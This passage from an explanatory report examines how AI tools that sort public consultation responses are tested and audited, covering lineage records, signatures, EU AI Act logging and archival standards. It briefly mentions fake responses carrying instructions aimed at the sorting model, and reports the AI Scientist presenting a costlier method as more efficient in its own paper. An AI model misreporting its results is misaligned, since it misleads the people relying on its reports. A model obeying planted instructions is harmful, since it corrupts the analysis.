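The Department for Transport tested CAT's mapping in two ways. In the blind test, people assigned themes without seeing CAT's output. In the non-blind test, social researchers started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| Measure | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
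| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Most of the gap comes from precision. People who worked without seeing CAT's output did not choose, on average, 29% of the themes it assigned to a response, while researchers who saw the output rejected only about 4%. One would expect this difference if people accept a debatable theme once they see it.

But the datasets also differed. Eight of the blind questions came from surveys of paid online participants, and crowd-workers assigned the themes. The non-blind questions came from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of residents in Kharkiv, Ukraine. The driving test responses averaged 28 words, and their subject may have made them easier to sort. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to anchoring. The department could measure this by giving the same responses to two groups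 of researchers and showing CAT's output to only one group. It could also add wrong themes to the output and count how many the researchers remove.

The blind test provides some good evidence for CAT. On all eight crowd-worker questions, CAT agreed with individual workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, and anchoring can't explain this. The workers' agreement with each other was low, however, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.54. Government researchers agreed with each other more on a question about national transport strategy, with a kappa of 0.77, while CAT's kappa with them was 0.60. On the Kharkiv question, where researchers edited CAT's output, CAT's kappa was higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.75 between people. Each comparison between researchers used only 50 responses, so the figures are uncertain.

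In normal use, checking the mapping is optional. The Department for Transport prefers officials to spend their time on the list of themes and the final report. CAT gives them a confidence interval for each theme's frequency, but the interval covers only the variation from sampling responses. If a theme appears in 20% of 25,600 responses, the interval runs from about 19.5% to 20.5%, even if the model has systematically assigned the theme to too many responses. The models' own probabilities did not help find these errors, because they were near certainty for every assignment the team tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

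### Theme rankings and rare views

The Incubator for AI argues that officials mainly need to know which themes are most common, so small errors in the counts matter little. To test this, it ranked the themes for each Pathways to Work question by frequency, before and after the reviewers' edits. Across 140 themes, the average change was half a place. Only four themes moved more than two places, and none moved more than three.

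This is useful evidence that the edits barely affected the order, but any mistake reviewers missed remained in both rankings. CAT's blind test avoids this problem, and its results varied more. The correlation between CAT's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.98 on two questions to 0.51 on another. The Department for Transport points out that many themes on the lowest-scoring question were almost equally common, so a few responses could change their order. But in that case, officials wouldn't learn much from the ranking even if it were correct.

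An average can also hide a large error in one theme. In a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged and Consult's F1 was 0.76. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page, the changes were concentrated on a few themes. This makes the problem easier to fix, but an auditor should check each theme before relying on its count.

The ranking test left out every theme raised in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. This is statistically reasonable because a rare theme can move many places when a few responses change, but it means the finding that errors barely affect rankings applies only to common themes. On a question with 5,000 responses, the test would exclude a theme that 240 people had raised.

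The F1 score isn't sensitive to rare views either. Suppose 50 of 5,000 people mention both a common problem and a rare one, and the tool always finds the common problem but misses the rare one. Each of those 50 responses scores 0.67. If the tool handles all the others perfectly, the overall F1 is still 0.997, even though the rare theme contains no responses.

Reviewers marked 4.5% of the answers in the single review, about 3,200, as making a point that the list of themes didn't cover. The Incubator for AI considers this low enough to show that no common theme was missing. That is reasonable, but an auditor looking for unusual views should start with these answers. Reviewers marked almost the same share of disabled and non-disabled people's answers this way, 4.41% and 4.39%, and Consult's F1 was also similar for both groups. So the test found no sign that the list worked less well for disabled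 people on average.

A model can't assign a response to a theme that isn't on the list, so a gap in the list affects everything that follows. In the blind test, CAT proposed 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. The mapping scores don't reflect the missing themes, because the mapping test used the human list. According to the Department for Transport, when John Francis and colleagues tested the two steps together in 2024, the best F1 was 0.45.

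Officials are supposed to fill the gaps by reading a random sample of responses. For a question with 5,000 responses, the department's calculator gives a sample size of 120 for about 95% confidence of seeing every theme, if there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of responses. But a view held by one respondent in a thousand has about an 11% chance of appearing in such a sample.

CAT's golden insights are meant to catch these views. In the live pilots, officials ended up with 749 golden insights, compared with 480 main themes, and CAT had proposed about 90% of those insights. An official can easily check a golden insight by opening the responses behind it. But to find one that CAT missed, they have to read the responses it didn't flag, which the tool is supposed to make unnecessary. The 90% therefore depends on how many missing insights the officials noticed in their samples.

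### Automated responses to the vaping consultation

Even an accurate link from a conclusion to a response is misleading if the response is fake. The 2023 smoking and vaping consultation received 118,756 responses. Officials concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them, about three quarters, and removed these before the analysis. The published results are based on the remaining 27,921.

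The UK government says the removed responses didn't follow the path a person would have taken through the form. Many were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Officials used an older form of topic modelling to group individuals' written comments by their words, and then named the themes.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the removed responses in a study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all of them targeted the question on restricting disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the study's figures for that question:

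| Responses counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All responses | 81.3% opposed restrictions |
| After removing the automated responses | 79.6% supported restrictions |

Removing the responses reversed the result, so it mattered far more than any of the mapping errors in the tests of Consult and CAT. An auditor who started with the 27,921 remaining responses could trace every theme correctly and never learn that others had been removed.

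Some news reports, such as *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026), blamed AI, but the study doesn't identify the technology or the sender. The removed responses contained ticked boxes but no written comments, so a simple script could have produced them, and they would have distorted the percentages but not the themes.

A language model could now write a different comment for each fake response. Consult or CAT might then sort the comments correctly, and the dashboard would link a popular theme to thousands of readable but fake responses. Reviewers would have no reason to change the themes, so the F1 score could be high. Fake responses could also contain instructions to the model that sorts them, and the Department for Transport is testing CAT against this. The text of a fake response may look genuine, so an auditor needs to know how and when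 each response arrived. Archivists likewise judge a record's reliability partly by how it was made.

Outsiders can rarely get this information. *Bot Mutiny* reports that the health department refused Maani and Gilmore's request for all the responses because of the cost, and withheld technical data about the automated ones, citing legal exemptions. The researchers eventually received the content of the automated responses, but could not check whether officials had classified them correctly. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of industry lobbying, used responses obtained by a journalist, who had limited the request to 13 named organisations to avoid a refusal on cost grounds.

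Independent checks matter because genuine responses can also look repetitive. In an earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging, which Maani and Gilmore cite, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Real people may send text a campaign wrote for them, so a filter that removed every duplicate would also remove their responses.

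## Data lineage: W3C PROV, signed records and legal logging duties

Officials could identify the automated responses to the vaping consultation partly because they knew when the responses had arrived and from which internet addresses. Someone has to save such details at the time, because nobody can recover them from the text later. A lineage record saves this kind of detail for every processing step by listing what data went in and what came out. Software can write the record automatically, and it stays useful after a developer has withdrawn the model. But it shows only what the model received, and readers can easily mistake that for what the model used.

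### The W3C PROV model

PROV is a general standard for describing where data came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in April 2013 as twelve documents. According to Dublin Core, people in fields as different as genomics and journalism can extend it for their own use. W3C's *PROV-DM*, the document that defines the model, builds every record from three kinds of item:

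- An **entity** is a thing, such as a file, a resident's statement or a model's answer.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a program is an activity.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Named relations connect these items. A programmer can write them with a software library such as prov, which is for the Python language. The bridge consultation would produce a record like this:

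| Item | Relation | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Statements 1 to 5 | wasAttributedTo | The residents who wrote them |
| Building the prompt | used | Statements 1 to 5 and the council's instruction |
| The prompt | wasGeneratedBy | Building the prompt |
| Running the model | used | The prompt |
| Running the model | wasAssociatedWith | The model and the officer who started it |
| The officer | actedOnBehalfOf | The council |
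| "The closure delays ambulances" | wasGeneratedBy | Running the model |

An auditor starts at the finding and works back to the model run, the prompt, the five statements and the residents. The record can also hold the time of each step, the model version and its settings. But it links all five statements to the finding in the same way, so the question about the library's opening hours looks just as important as the paramedics' ten minutes.

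PROV has another relation, wasDerivedFrom, that could separate them. W3C warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. In its example, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The standard doesn't define a test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide. If the council's software automatically linked the finding to everything in the prompt, the record would wrongly show the library question as one of the finding's origins. An officer could instead link only statements 1 and 2, but the record would then contain the officer's opinion about where the finding came from.

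PROV also has a catch-all relation, wasInfluencedBy, that covers the other relations. Recording it doesn't mean anyone has checked whether the finding would change without the input.

### OpenLineage and OpenTelemetry

OpenLineage is an open standard for recording data pipelines, the programs that regularly move and transform an organisation's data. It describes a job (the program), a run (one execution of it) and the datasets that the run read and wrote. When a run starts or finishes, the pipeline sends a message with the run's identifier, the time and the datasets' names. In PROV terms, a run is an activity and a dataset is an entity.

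A dataset is usually a whole table or file, so the record for the bridge consultation might show that a table of responses went in and a table of findings came out. OpenLineage can add which columns fed which other columns, but an auditor needs to trace rows, because each row is one resident's response. This matters most when a tool splits a large consultation into batches, as Consult and CAT do. To find out which responses the model was given when it proposed a theme, the auditor needs a list of response numbers for each batch, and the developers have to decide to store that list.

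OpenTelemetry is another open standard, used for recording how software handles a request. A trace covers the whole request and is made up of spans, each of which records one step's start and end times and the step that called it. Conventions for generative AI add details such as the model's name and the number of tokens it read. In 2025 these conventions advised tools not to store the text of prompts and answers unless the user turned this on, because the text may contain personal data. A council that kept the default settings could therefore have a detailed trace of the model run that contained none of the residents' words.

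### Recording the steps of AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents. It adds types for agents, the tools they run, model calls, prompts and responses. A programmer marks each tool with a line of code and routes model calls through a small piece of software, which saves every prompt and response along with the model's name, provider and settings.

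The researchers demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model tests options for the next one, and GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print. With the record, a user can retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or trace faulty data back to a sensor.

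The record cannot fully answer two of Souza and colleagues' example queries. One is meant to show how a decision influenced later activities, but it simply follows every recorded use forwards. Because each decision feeds the next, a query about layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print would return the decisions for all 998 later layers, even if a different decision at layer 2 would have changed none of them. The other is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's response, which is only the model's own account. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they did not measure how much the recording slowed the workflow or whether it missed any steps.

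*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a similar record for a system in which a controller hands earlier pieces of work to new AI workers. If *Cⱼ* is the set of earlier pieces supplied to the worker that produced *yⱼ*, the recorded links are

*E* = all pairs (*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) where *yᵢ* is in *Cⱼ*

A worker that receives a proof and a critique of it, and then repairs the proof, gets a link from each. The link from the critique would be there even if the worker had ignored the critique. The paper also notes that the links cover only what the controller handed over, so they may miss information that passed in other ways.

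### Logged, inferred and declared links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, sort the links in a record by how they got there:

| Origin | Where the link comes from | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | Software logged it as it happened | The model run used the prompt |
| Inferred | A person, a model or an experiment established it afterwards | Deleting statements 1 and 2 changed the finding |
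| Declared | The AI system reported it | The model cited statement 2 |

Software can log that a step used an input, but whether the input affected the step's arguments or behaviour always has to be inferred, for instance by rerunning the step without it. Whether evidence supports a claim also has to be inferred or declared, because it depends on comparing two texts. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, and count a model's stated reasoning among them. They recommend evaluating logged links and judgements separately. Otherwise, a record could score 95% for accuracy because the software logged thousands of routine steps correctly, even if most of its links between claims and evidence were wrong.

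None of the benchmarks in the survey tests a complete chain from the original inputs to the final output, so the coverage of these tools is largely unknown. The survey started with 15 works and followed citations, so it may have missed a relevant test.

### What a complete record can rule out

A complete lineage record is most conclusive when it rules an input out. Suppose a sixth resident sent the council a letter about the bridge, and nobody scanned it. The record shows a prompt with five statements and no letter, so an auditor can establish, without any access to the model, that the letter can't have influenced the finding through the model's context. Any of the five statements in the prompt might have influenced it, and the auditor would need an experiment such as ContextCite's deletions to find out which ones did.

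Even the negative conclusion can be wrong if text was copied. Perhaps the sixth resident also posted the letter in an online neighbourhood group, and the author of statement 2 took the ten-minute figure from there. Some of the letter's content would then have reached the model even though the letter itself did not. PROV can represent this with a derivation link between the two texts, if someone knows about the copying. An auditor can search the prompt for distinctive phrases from the letter, though a paraphrase would be harder to find. The letter could also have influenced the prompt through an officer who read it and then typed "pay special attention to the emergency services" into the instruction.

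The letter could also have reached the model through its training data. If a local newspaper had printed the letter years ago, the model might have learned from it, and the prompt would contain no trace of that. The record can rule this out if it identifies the model version and the resident wrote the letter after that version's training ended.

Incomplete logs are the most common problem. The council's software might save the statements but omit the instruction, search results, notes the system kept from earlier sessions, or text that the model's provider adds to every prompt. A log can also list too much. For example, MS-Agent's searcher drops the end of a long page, so a log entry for the page doesn't show that the model received all of it. The safest record is the exact text sent to the model.

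Earlier steps need records too. If a program first reads 1,000 statements and passes 100 to the model, the other 900 may have affected which 100 the program chose. A filter that removes duplicates, for example, might drop statement 2 because it resembles statement 1. The final prompt would show that statement 2 was absent, but an auditor would need the filter's log to learn why.

A log can't prove its own completeness, but an auditor can test it from outside:

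- **Compare the token counts.** Model providers usually report how many tokens they processed. If the provider counted 900 and the saved prompt has 400, some text is missing from the log.
- **Send a marked test statement.** The auditor submits a statement with an unusual phrase and checks that the phrase appears in every log where it should.
- **Rerun the saved prompt.** If the same model version rarely produces the finding from the saved text, the original run may have included something else.

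The rerun can succeed even when the log omits something important. If the five statements alone would have produced the ambulance finding, the rerun will reproduce it without the officer's extra line.

### The case for linking claims to evidence

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should record the links between claims and evidence while they work. In their view, agents can now write reports so easily that checking has become the bottleneck. PROV and ordinary logs can show what ran, but not which evidence supports each claim. Rerunning the agent doesn't solve this, because the model may make different choices the second time.

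The main example is the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a model. The method it tried raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the system still described this as better efficiency in its paper. The logs contained the measurements, but outside evaluators spent hours on the code and logs to work out what had happened. A direct link from the efficiency claim to the measurements would have made the conflict much easier to find.

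Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph with three kinds of node: sources, reasoning steps and claims. A link can mark that one node supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. A support link also carries a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the text backs the claim. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, and they define four measures:

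coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources ÷ all claims

soundness = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all such conflicts

audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim

Suppose the council's report read: "The closure delays ambulances [1][2]. It has made nights noisier [3]. Residents want the bridge reopened [4]." Every claim cites a statement, so coverage is 3 out of 3. But statement 4 is a request to keep the bridge closed, so soundness is at most 3 out of 4. It falls to 2 out of 4 if a strict judge decides that one late ambulance doesn't show a general delay. The score depends on the support threshold, which Rasheed and colleagues leave to each field.

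Contradiction transparency is harder to measure, because someone has to know about all the conflicts to calculate the share that the report mentions, and 1,000 statements make 499,500 pairs to compare. For audit effort, the researchers suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick substitute for timing experts, but a claim with a single wrong citation would then look very easy to check.

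This is a position paper, with no experiments to test any of this. Its worked example has two different explanations for a soundness score of 0.25. In the caption, the score is one valid citation out of four, which fits the definition. In the text, it is one traceable claim out of four, although the example has only three claims.

### Objections to recording the links

Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that larger models will solve the problem. They reply that readers need to see the sources even when a report is correct. This is convincing, since a council has to justify its finding to residents however good the model is. They also blame bad citations on a mathematical limit that they say better training can't fix, because search by similarity finds texts on the same topic whether they support a claim or refute it. Such searches do have this weakness, but a model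 reads the texts afterwards and can often tell the difference. In Buchmann and Gurevych's test, GPT-5.2 cited all the necessary evidence when one document was enough.

They argue that logs are not sufficient, because the AI Scientist's logs did not show why it treated higher accuracy as efficiency. They also argue that such choices happen in a model's activations, which disappear once it has written its text. A reasoning step that the model writes into a graph doesn't recover those activations either. It is what Wang and colleagues call a declared link, and it may be a plausible explanation made up afterwards. The links from claims to sources are more useful, because a reader can check them against the sources.

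The remaining objections are that the graphs are too expensive and slow the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues cite studies in which graph-based memory made agents cheaper or more successful, but those studies concern how well agents do their tasks, not the expense of verifying a report. They also estimate that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. A computer can look up a link that quickly, but deciding whether statement 1 supports a general claim about delays requires reading both. Their best reply is that a short delay is better than having to correct a false report after people have relied on it. That makes sense for a consultation that leads to a decision, but less so for a quick internal summary.

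### Who would check the links?

The model that writes a report could also record which inputs support its conclusions, but those links could be wrong. The AI Scientist called higher accuracy "efficiency", and a system that makes this error could also record its accuracy measurements as support for the efficiency claim.

Rasheed and colleagues want other AI agents to challenge each link while the report is being written, and to keep unverified claims out of it. They acknowledge that reviewing agents often share the writer's evidence, so they check only whether the report is consistent with it. To do more, a reviewer would have to read the residents' original statements instead of the writer's notes. Even then it would make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic judge disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences.

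Checking 10,000 links by hand would take about 53 hours at the 19 seconds that Consult's reviewers typically spent on an answer. It is more realistic to have a model check every link and people check a random sample, plus every link behind a conclusion that affects the decision. The record should include who or what judged each link. PROV can represent each judgement as an activity with its own agent and time. If the sample shows that one model often accepts weak evidence, the auditor can find every other link that model approved.

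Residents could also check the links to their own statements, and the resident who wrote statement 4 would notice immediately that the report had reversed their view. All of these checks test whether the linked statements support the report's conclusions, but they don't show whether the statements influenced those conclusions.

### Hashes and digital signatures

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the record since the run. It helps to store a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different one. If the council stores the hash of statement 2 and an officer later changes "ten minutes" to "two minutes", the hash of the new text will not match the stored one.

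The officer could also replace the stored hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in the calculation of each new one:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Changing entry 2 then changes the hash of every later entry. An officer with full control of the system could still recalculate the whole chain, so the council should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor or a timestamping service.

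A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the record. The council holds a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the record)

result = Verify(public key, hash of the record, signature)

Anyone can run the second step, but only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes. A certificate from a trusted organisation then connects the public key to the council's name. Suppose the council signs its log and an outside auditor keeps the latest hash:

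| What happens | Would the checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An officer edits a statement after the auditor receives the hash | Yes |
| An officer deletes an entry after the auditor receives the hash | Yes |
| An officer leaves out statement 2 before the software writes the log | No |
| A resident invents the ambulance delay | No |
| The model misreads a statement | No |
| A thief signs a new false log with the council's key | Not until someone discovers the theft |

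A valid signature shows that a holder of the key signed exactly this text. The text can still be false, because signing doesn't check whether it is true. But if the council signs its record immediately, before anyone complains about the finding, it can't quietly rewrite the record in response to a complaint.

To make a missing statement easier to discover, the council could also give each resident a receipt with the hash of their statement and publish a list of the hashes that went into the analysis. The resident who wrote statement 2 could then look for their hash without seeing anyone else's response. Very short statements would need a random number added before hashing, or people could guess the text and check its hash against the list.

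Few agent systems seem to offer this protection. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident or signed traces in descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed. Without them, an auditor has to trust whoever holds the trace. Other software does include this protection. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the documentation of a software project, describes a bundle of logs whose integrity an auditor can check offline.

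### C2PA Content Credentials

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies signatures to published files, especially photographs and video. Its members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its Content Credentials are signed information attached to a file. They contain a hash of the file's content and can include the device or software that made the file, later edits, whether AI generated it, and any earlier files, called ingredients, that went into it. A viewer's software checks that the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

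C2PA does not claim to verify that the signed information is true. In 2025, for example, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera could combine exposures in a way that made it put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken, including an AI-generated one. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

The council could publish its report as a PDF with Content Credentials and list the file of responses as an ingredient. Readers could then confirm that the report came from the council and that nobody had altered it since. Because the credentials describe whole files, they would not connect the ambulance finding to statements 1 and 2. They would also be lost if someone copied the finding into an email, and many websites remove them from uploaded files, so missing credentials are not a sign of forgery.

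### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and asylum decisions. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties in July 2026.

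| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III systems |

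The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The right probably has little practical effect before then.

If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but Bernstein's guide mistakenly gives that period for the logs of high-risk systems.

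### Would these duties let an auditor trace one conclusion?

The Act would not cover the bridge consultation even in an EU country, because Annex III doesn't list the analysis of public comments. Annex III does list systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, so the Act might cover a tool like the Home Office's. Its provider could still argue that a summary is only preparatory work, which the Act exempts in some cases. The Act doesn't apply to the British tools as long as they are used only in the United Kingdom.

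*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires covered systems to keep logs that help identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after its release, and let the deployer monitor its operation. It doesn't list tracing a single output to its inputs as a purpose. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, have required minimum contents, which include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use such a log to find the image behind one match. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide. A provider could perhaps comply with a log of times, errors and model versions without the prompt.

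Technical standards could fill in the details, but most are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had come out, on how providers manage quality.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak human oversight. Courts have yet to test this interpretation, but the asylum tool shows why it matters. The Home Office relies on caseworkers to read the full transcript, and a log of the model's inputs and outputs couldn't show whether they did. Logging which documents each caseworker opened would at least show who never opened the transcript.

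The EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers more decisions than the EU's data protection rule, which applies to fully automated decisions. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the right also applies when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For an asylum refusal, it might write that a model summarised the interview and that a caseworker found the claimant's account inconsistent. That explanation could satisfy the law without revealing that the summary left out a beating the claimant had described.

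The logs might reveal a faulty summary if they included both the transcript and the summary, but the Act gives claimants no general right to see them. Supervisory authorities can request logs from providers. An asylum appeal can easily take longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a deployer that kept them only that long may have deleted them by the time a lawyer suspects a faulty summary, unless another law required it to keep them.

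## What archival standards require of a trustworthy record

A dispute about the bridge could begin years after the council ran the model. By then an auditor would depend on files that other people had made, copied and stored, and couldn't assume the files were complete or unaltered. Archivists face this problem with every collection they take in, and they have worked out detailed criteria for judging records, which are documents that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it.

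### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Much of the current thinking comes from InterPARES, an international research project on preserving digital records that began in 1999. As Duranti and Blanchette, in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, explain, its first phase dealt mostly with records of administrative work. InterPARES separates three qualities that people often lump together as "trustworthy":

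| Quality | What it means | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The record can stand for the facts it describes, because its form is complete and someone controlled how it was made | A log written during the model run is more reliable than an officer's recollection a month later |
| Accuracy | The content is correct and precise | The paramedics' "ten minutes" might really be six |
| Authenticity | The record is what it claims to be, and nobody has tampered with it or corrupted it | The file holds statement 2 as the resident sent it |

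A resident who invents an ambulance delay sends the council an authentic statement with false content. If an officer later corrects the stored copy, it becomes more accurate but is no longer an authentic copy of what the resident wrote.

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity covers the details that distinguish a record from all others, such as its author, date, and subject. Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects.

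What counts as essential depends on the record. An authentic copy of an email may need only the text, the names and the date, whereas a copy of a map has to keep its colours. This standard is looser than requiring matching hashes, since a hash changes if a single character does. If the council converts its statements to a new file format, every hash will change, although the statements may still be authentic. For a prompt, the exact text and the order of the statements are probably essential, since small changes to either can change a model's answer.

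### The archival bond

One of the identity details is the archival bond, the relationship between a record and the other records from the same activity. It arises when someone makes or receives a record and files it. Organisations usually express it with a file number or classification code.

On its own, "Keep it closed" in Statement 4 could refer to a bridge, a school or a swimming pool. Its bond with the other statements and the council's request for comments makes it clear that it refers to the bridge. The bond can also expose a gap. If the file numbers run from 1 to 6 but the file holds only five statements, an auditor knows to ask about the missing one.

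Like lineage, the bond treats all five statements alike, including the question about the library, so it can't show which ones support or influenced the finding.

InterPARES based its requirements on more than thirty case studies of systems such as student registers and patent files in seven countries. Many of these systems did not record the archival bond. An AI tool that keeps its chats in a log separate from the consultation file would have the same weakness.

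### Presuming that a digital record is authentic

Courts and archivists traditionally presume that a record is authentic if the organisation that made it relies on it in its ordinary work. InterPARES considers this too weak for digital records, because saving, opening and moving a file can all change it. An archive therefore needs evidence of how the organisation made and looked after its records. InterPARES sets out eight requirements, which the council could meet as follows:

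| Requirement | What the council could do |
|---|---|
| A.1 Attach identity and integrity details to every record | Store each statement with its sender, dates, file number and any later changes |
| A.2 Control access | Let only named officers edit or delete, and log what they do |
| A.3 Protect against loss and corruption | Make regular back-ups and test that they work |
| A.4 Protect against ageing media and software | Export the records before replacing the consultation software |
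| A.5 Fix the form of each type of record | Use one template for every model run |
| A.6 Set rules for authentication | Decide who confirms that a record is authentic, and how |
| A.7 Identify the authoritative copy | Mark which version of the finding is official |
| A.8 Transfer the supporting documents | Send the logs to the archive together with the statements |

The more requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic, but there is no pass mark. The rules are stricter once the records are in an archive. Before the archive can certify a copy as authentic, it has to show unbroken custody and effective controls, document how it made the copy, and describe the changes the records have gone through.

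If the presumption is weak, the archive has to verify the records individually. It can compare them with back-ups or copies held elsewhere, look them up in a register of correspondence, examine audit trails, or ask a trusted third party. An auditor could do the same for the bridge, for instance by asking the resident who wrote statement 2 to provide the email from their sent folder.

*Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes an attempt to automate such comparisons. From 2017 to 2019, the University of Surrey, the UK's National Archives and two partners tested ARCHANGEL, which stored hashes (codes computed from archived files) on a ledger shared among several institutions. If an archive altered a file, the file would no longer match its hash on the ledger. The method worked on a small collection of videos, but every institution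 needed staff and equipment to keep it running. A council is more likely to send its hashes to one outside auditor.

### Who is the author of an AI finding?

InterPARES's identity details assume that people write records. The author is the person or organisation with the authority to issue the record, and the writer is the one with the authority and ability to word it. Both must be persons in the legal sense, so a model can't be either. For "The closure delays ambulances", the details might be:

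| Detail | Value |
|---|---|
| Author | The council |
| Writer | The officer who accepted the sentence |
| Addressee | The council's transport committee |
| Matter | The consultation on the bridge closure |
| Dates | When the model produced the sentence, when the officer filed it, and when the committee received it |
| Archival bond | The file number it shares with the statements, the prompt and the committee's decision |
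| Attachments | The five statements |

This gets responsibility right, since the council has to answer for the finding. But someone who saw only these details would think the officer had written the sentence. The record needs another field to identify the software, and later standards provide one.

### ISO 15489-1, OAIS and PREMIS

ISO 15489-1, the international standard for managing records, has a second edition from 2016. It gives authoritative records four characteristics:

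| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record is what it claims to be, and came from the stated person at the stated time |
| Reliability | People can trust the content as a full and accurate account of what happened |
| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered |
| Usability | People can find, open and understand the record within a reasonable time |

ISO lists integrity separately and includes accuracy in reliability, whereas InterPARES treats integrity as part of authenticity. An auditor comparing two policies should therefore check which definitions each one uses. Usability is the most practical addition, because a perfectly preserved log is useless if only the supplier's discontinued software can read it.

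The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) describes what an archive must do to keep digital material usable for decades. Space agencies developed it, and its third version came out in December 2024. An archive that follows OAIS stores each item with an identifier, its context, its history of custody, any access restrictions, and fixity information, such as a hash, that can reveal whether the file has changed. The archive must also ensure that its intended users can understand the material without asking the people who made it. A note that the council ran the model at "temperature 0.2" wouldn't meet that requirement unless the file explained that this setting controls how much the model's answers vary.

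PREMIS is a standard for recording what happens to a digital object. A working group developed it from 2003 to 2005, and version 3 dates from 2015. It records events, such as copying a file or checking its hash, and links them to the people and software responsible. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a group of US federal agencies that set digitisation guidelines, shows how archives could use the existing PREMIS fields for AI. Applied to the bridge, the record of the model run would look like this:

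| Question | PREMIS field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | eventType and eventDetail | A model summarised five statements |
| When? | eventDateTime | The date and time of the run |
| Which software? | linkingAgentIdentifier | The model's name and version |
| Who checked it? | linkingAgentRole, with the value "human reviewer" | The officer |
| What went in? | Linked object with the role "source" | The statements and the instruction |
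| What came out? | Linked object with the role "outcome" | "The closure delays ambulances" |

A PREMIS record closely resembles a PROV record and has the same limit. But archives already use PREMIS, so the council could hand over its records without inventing a format.

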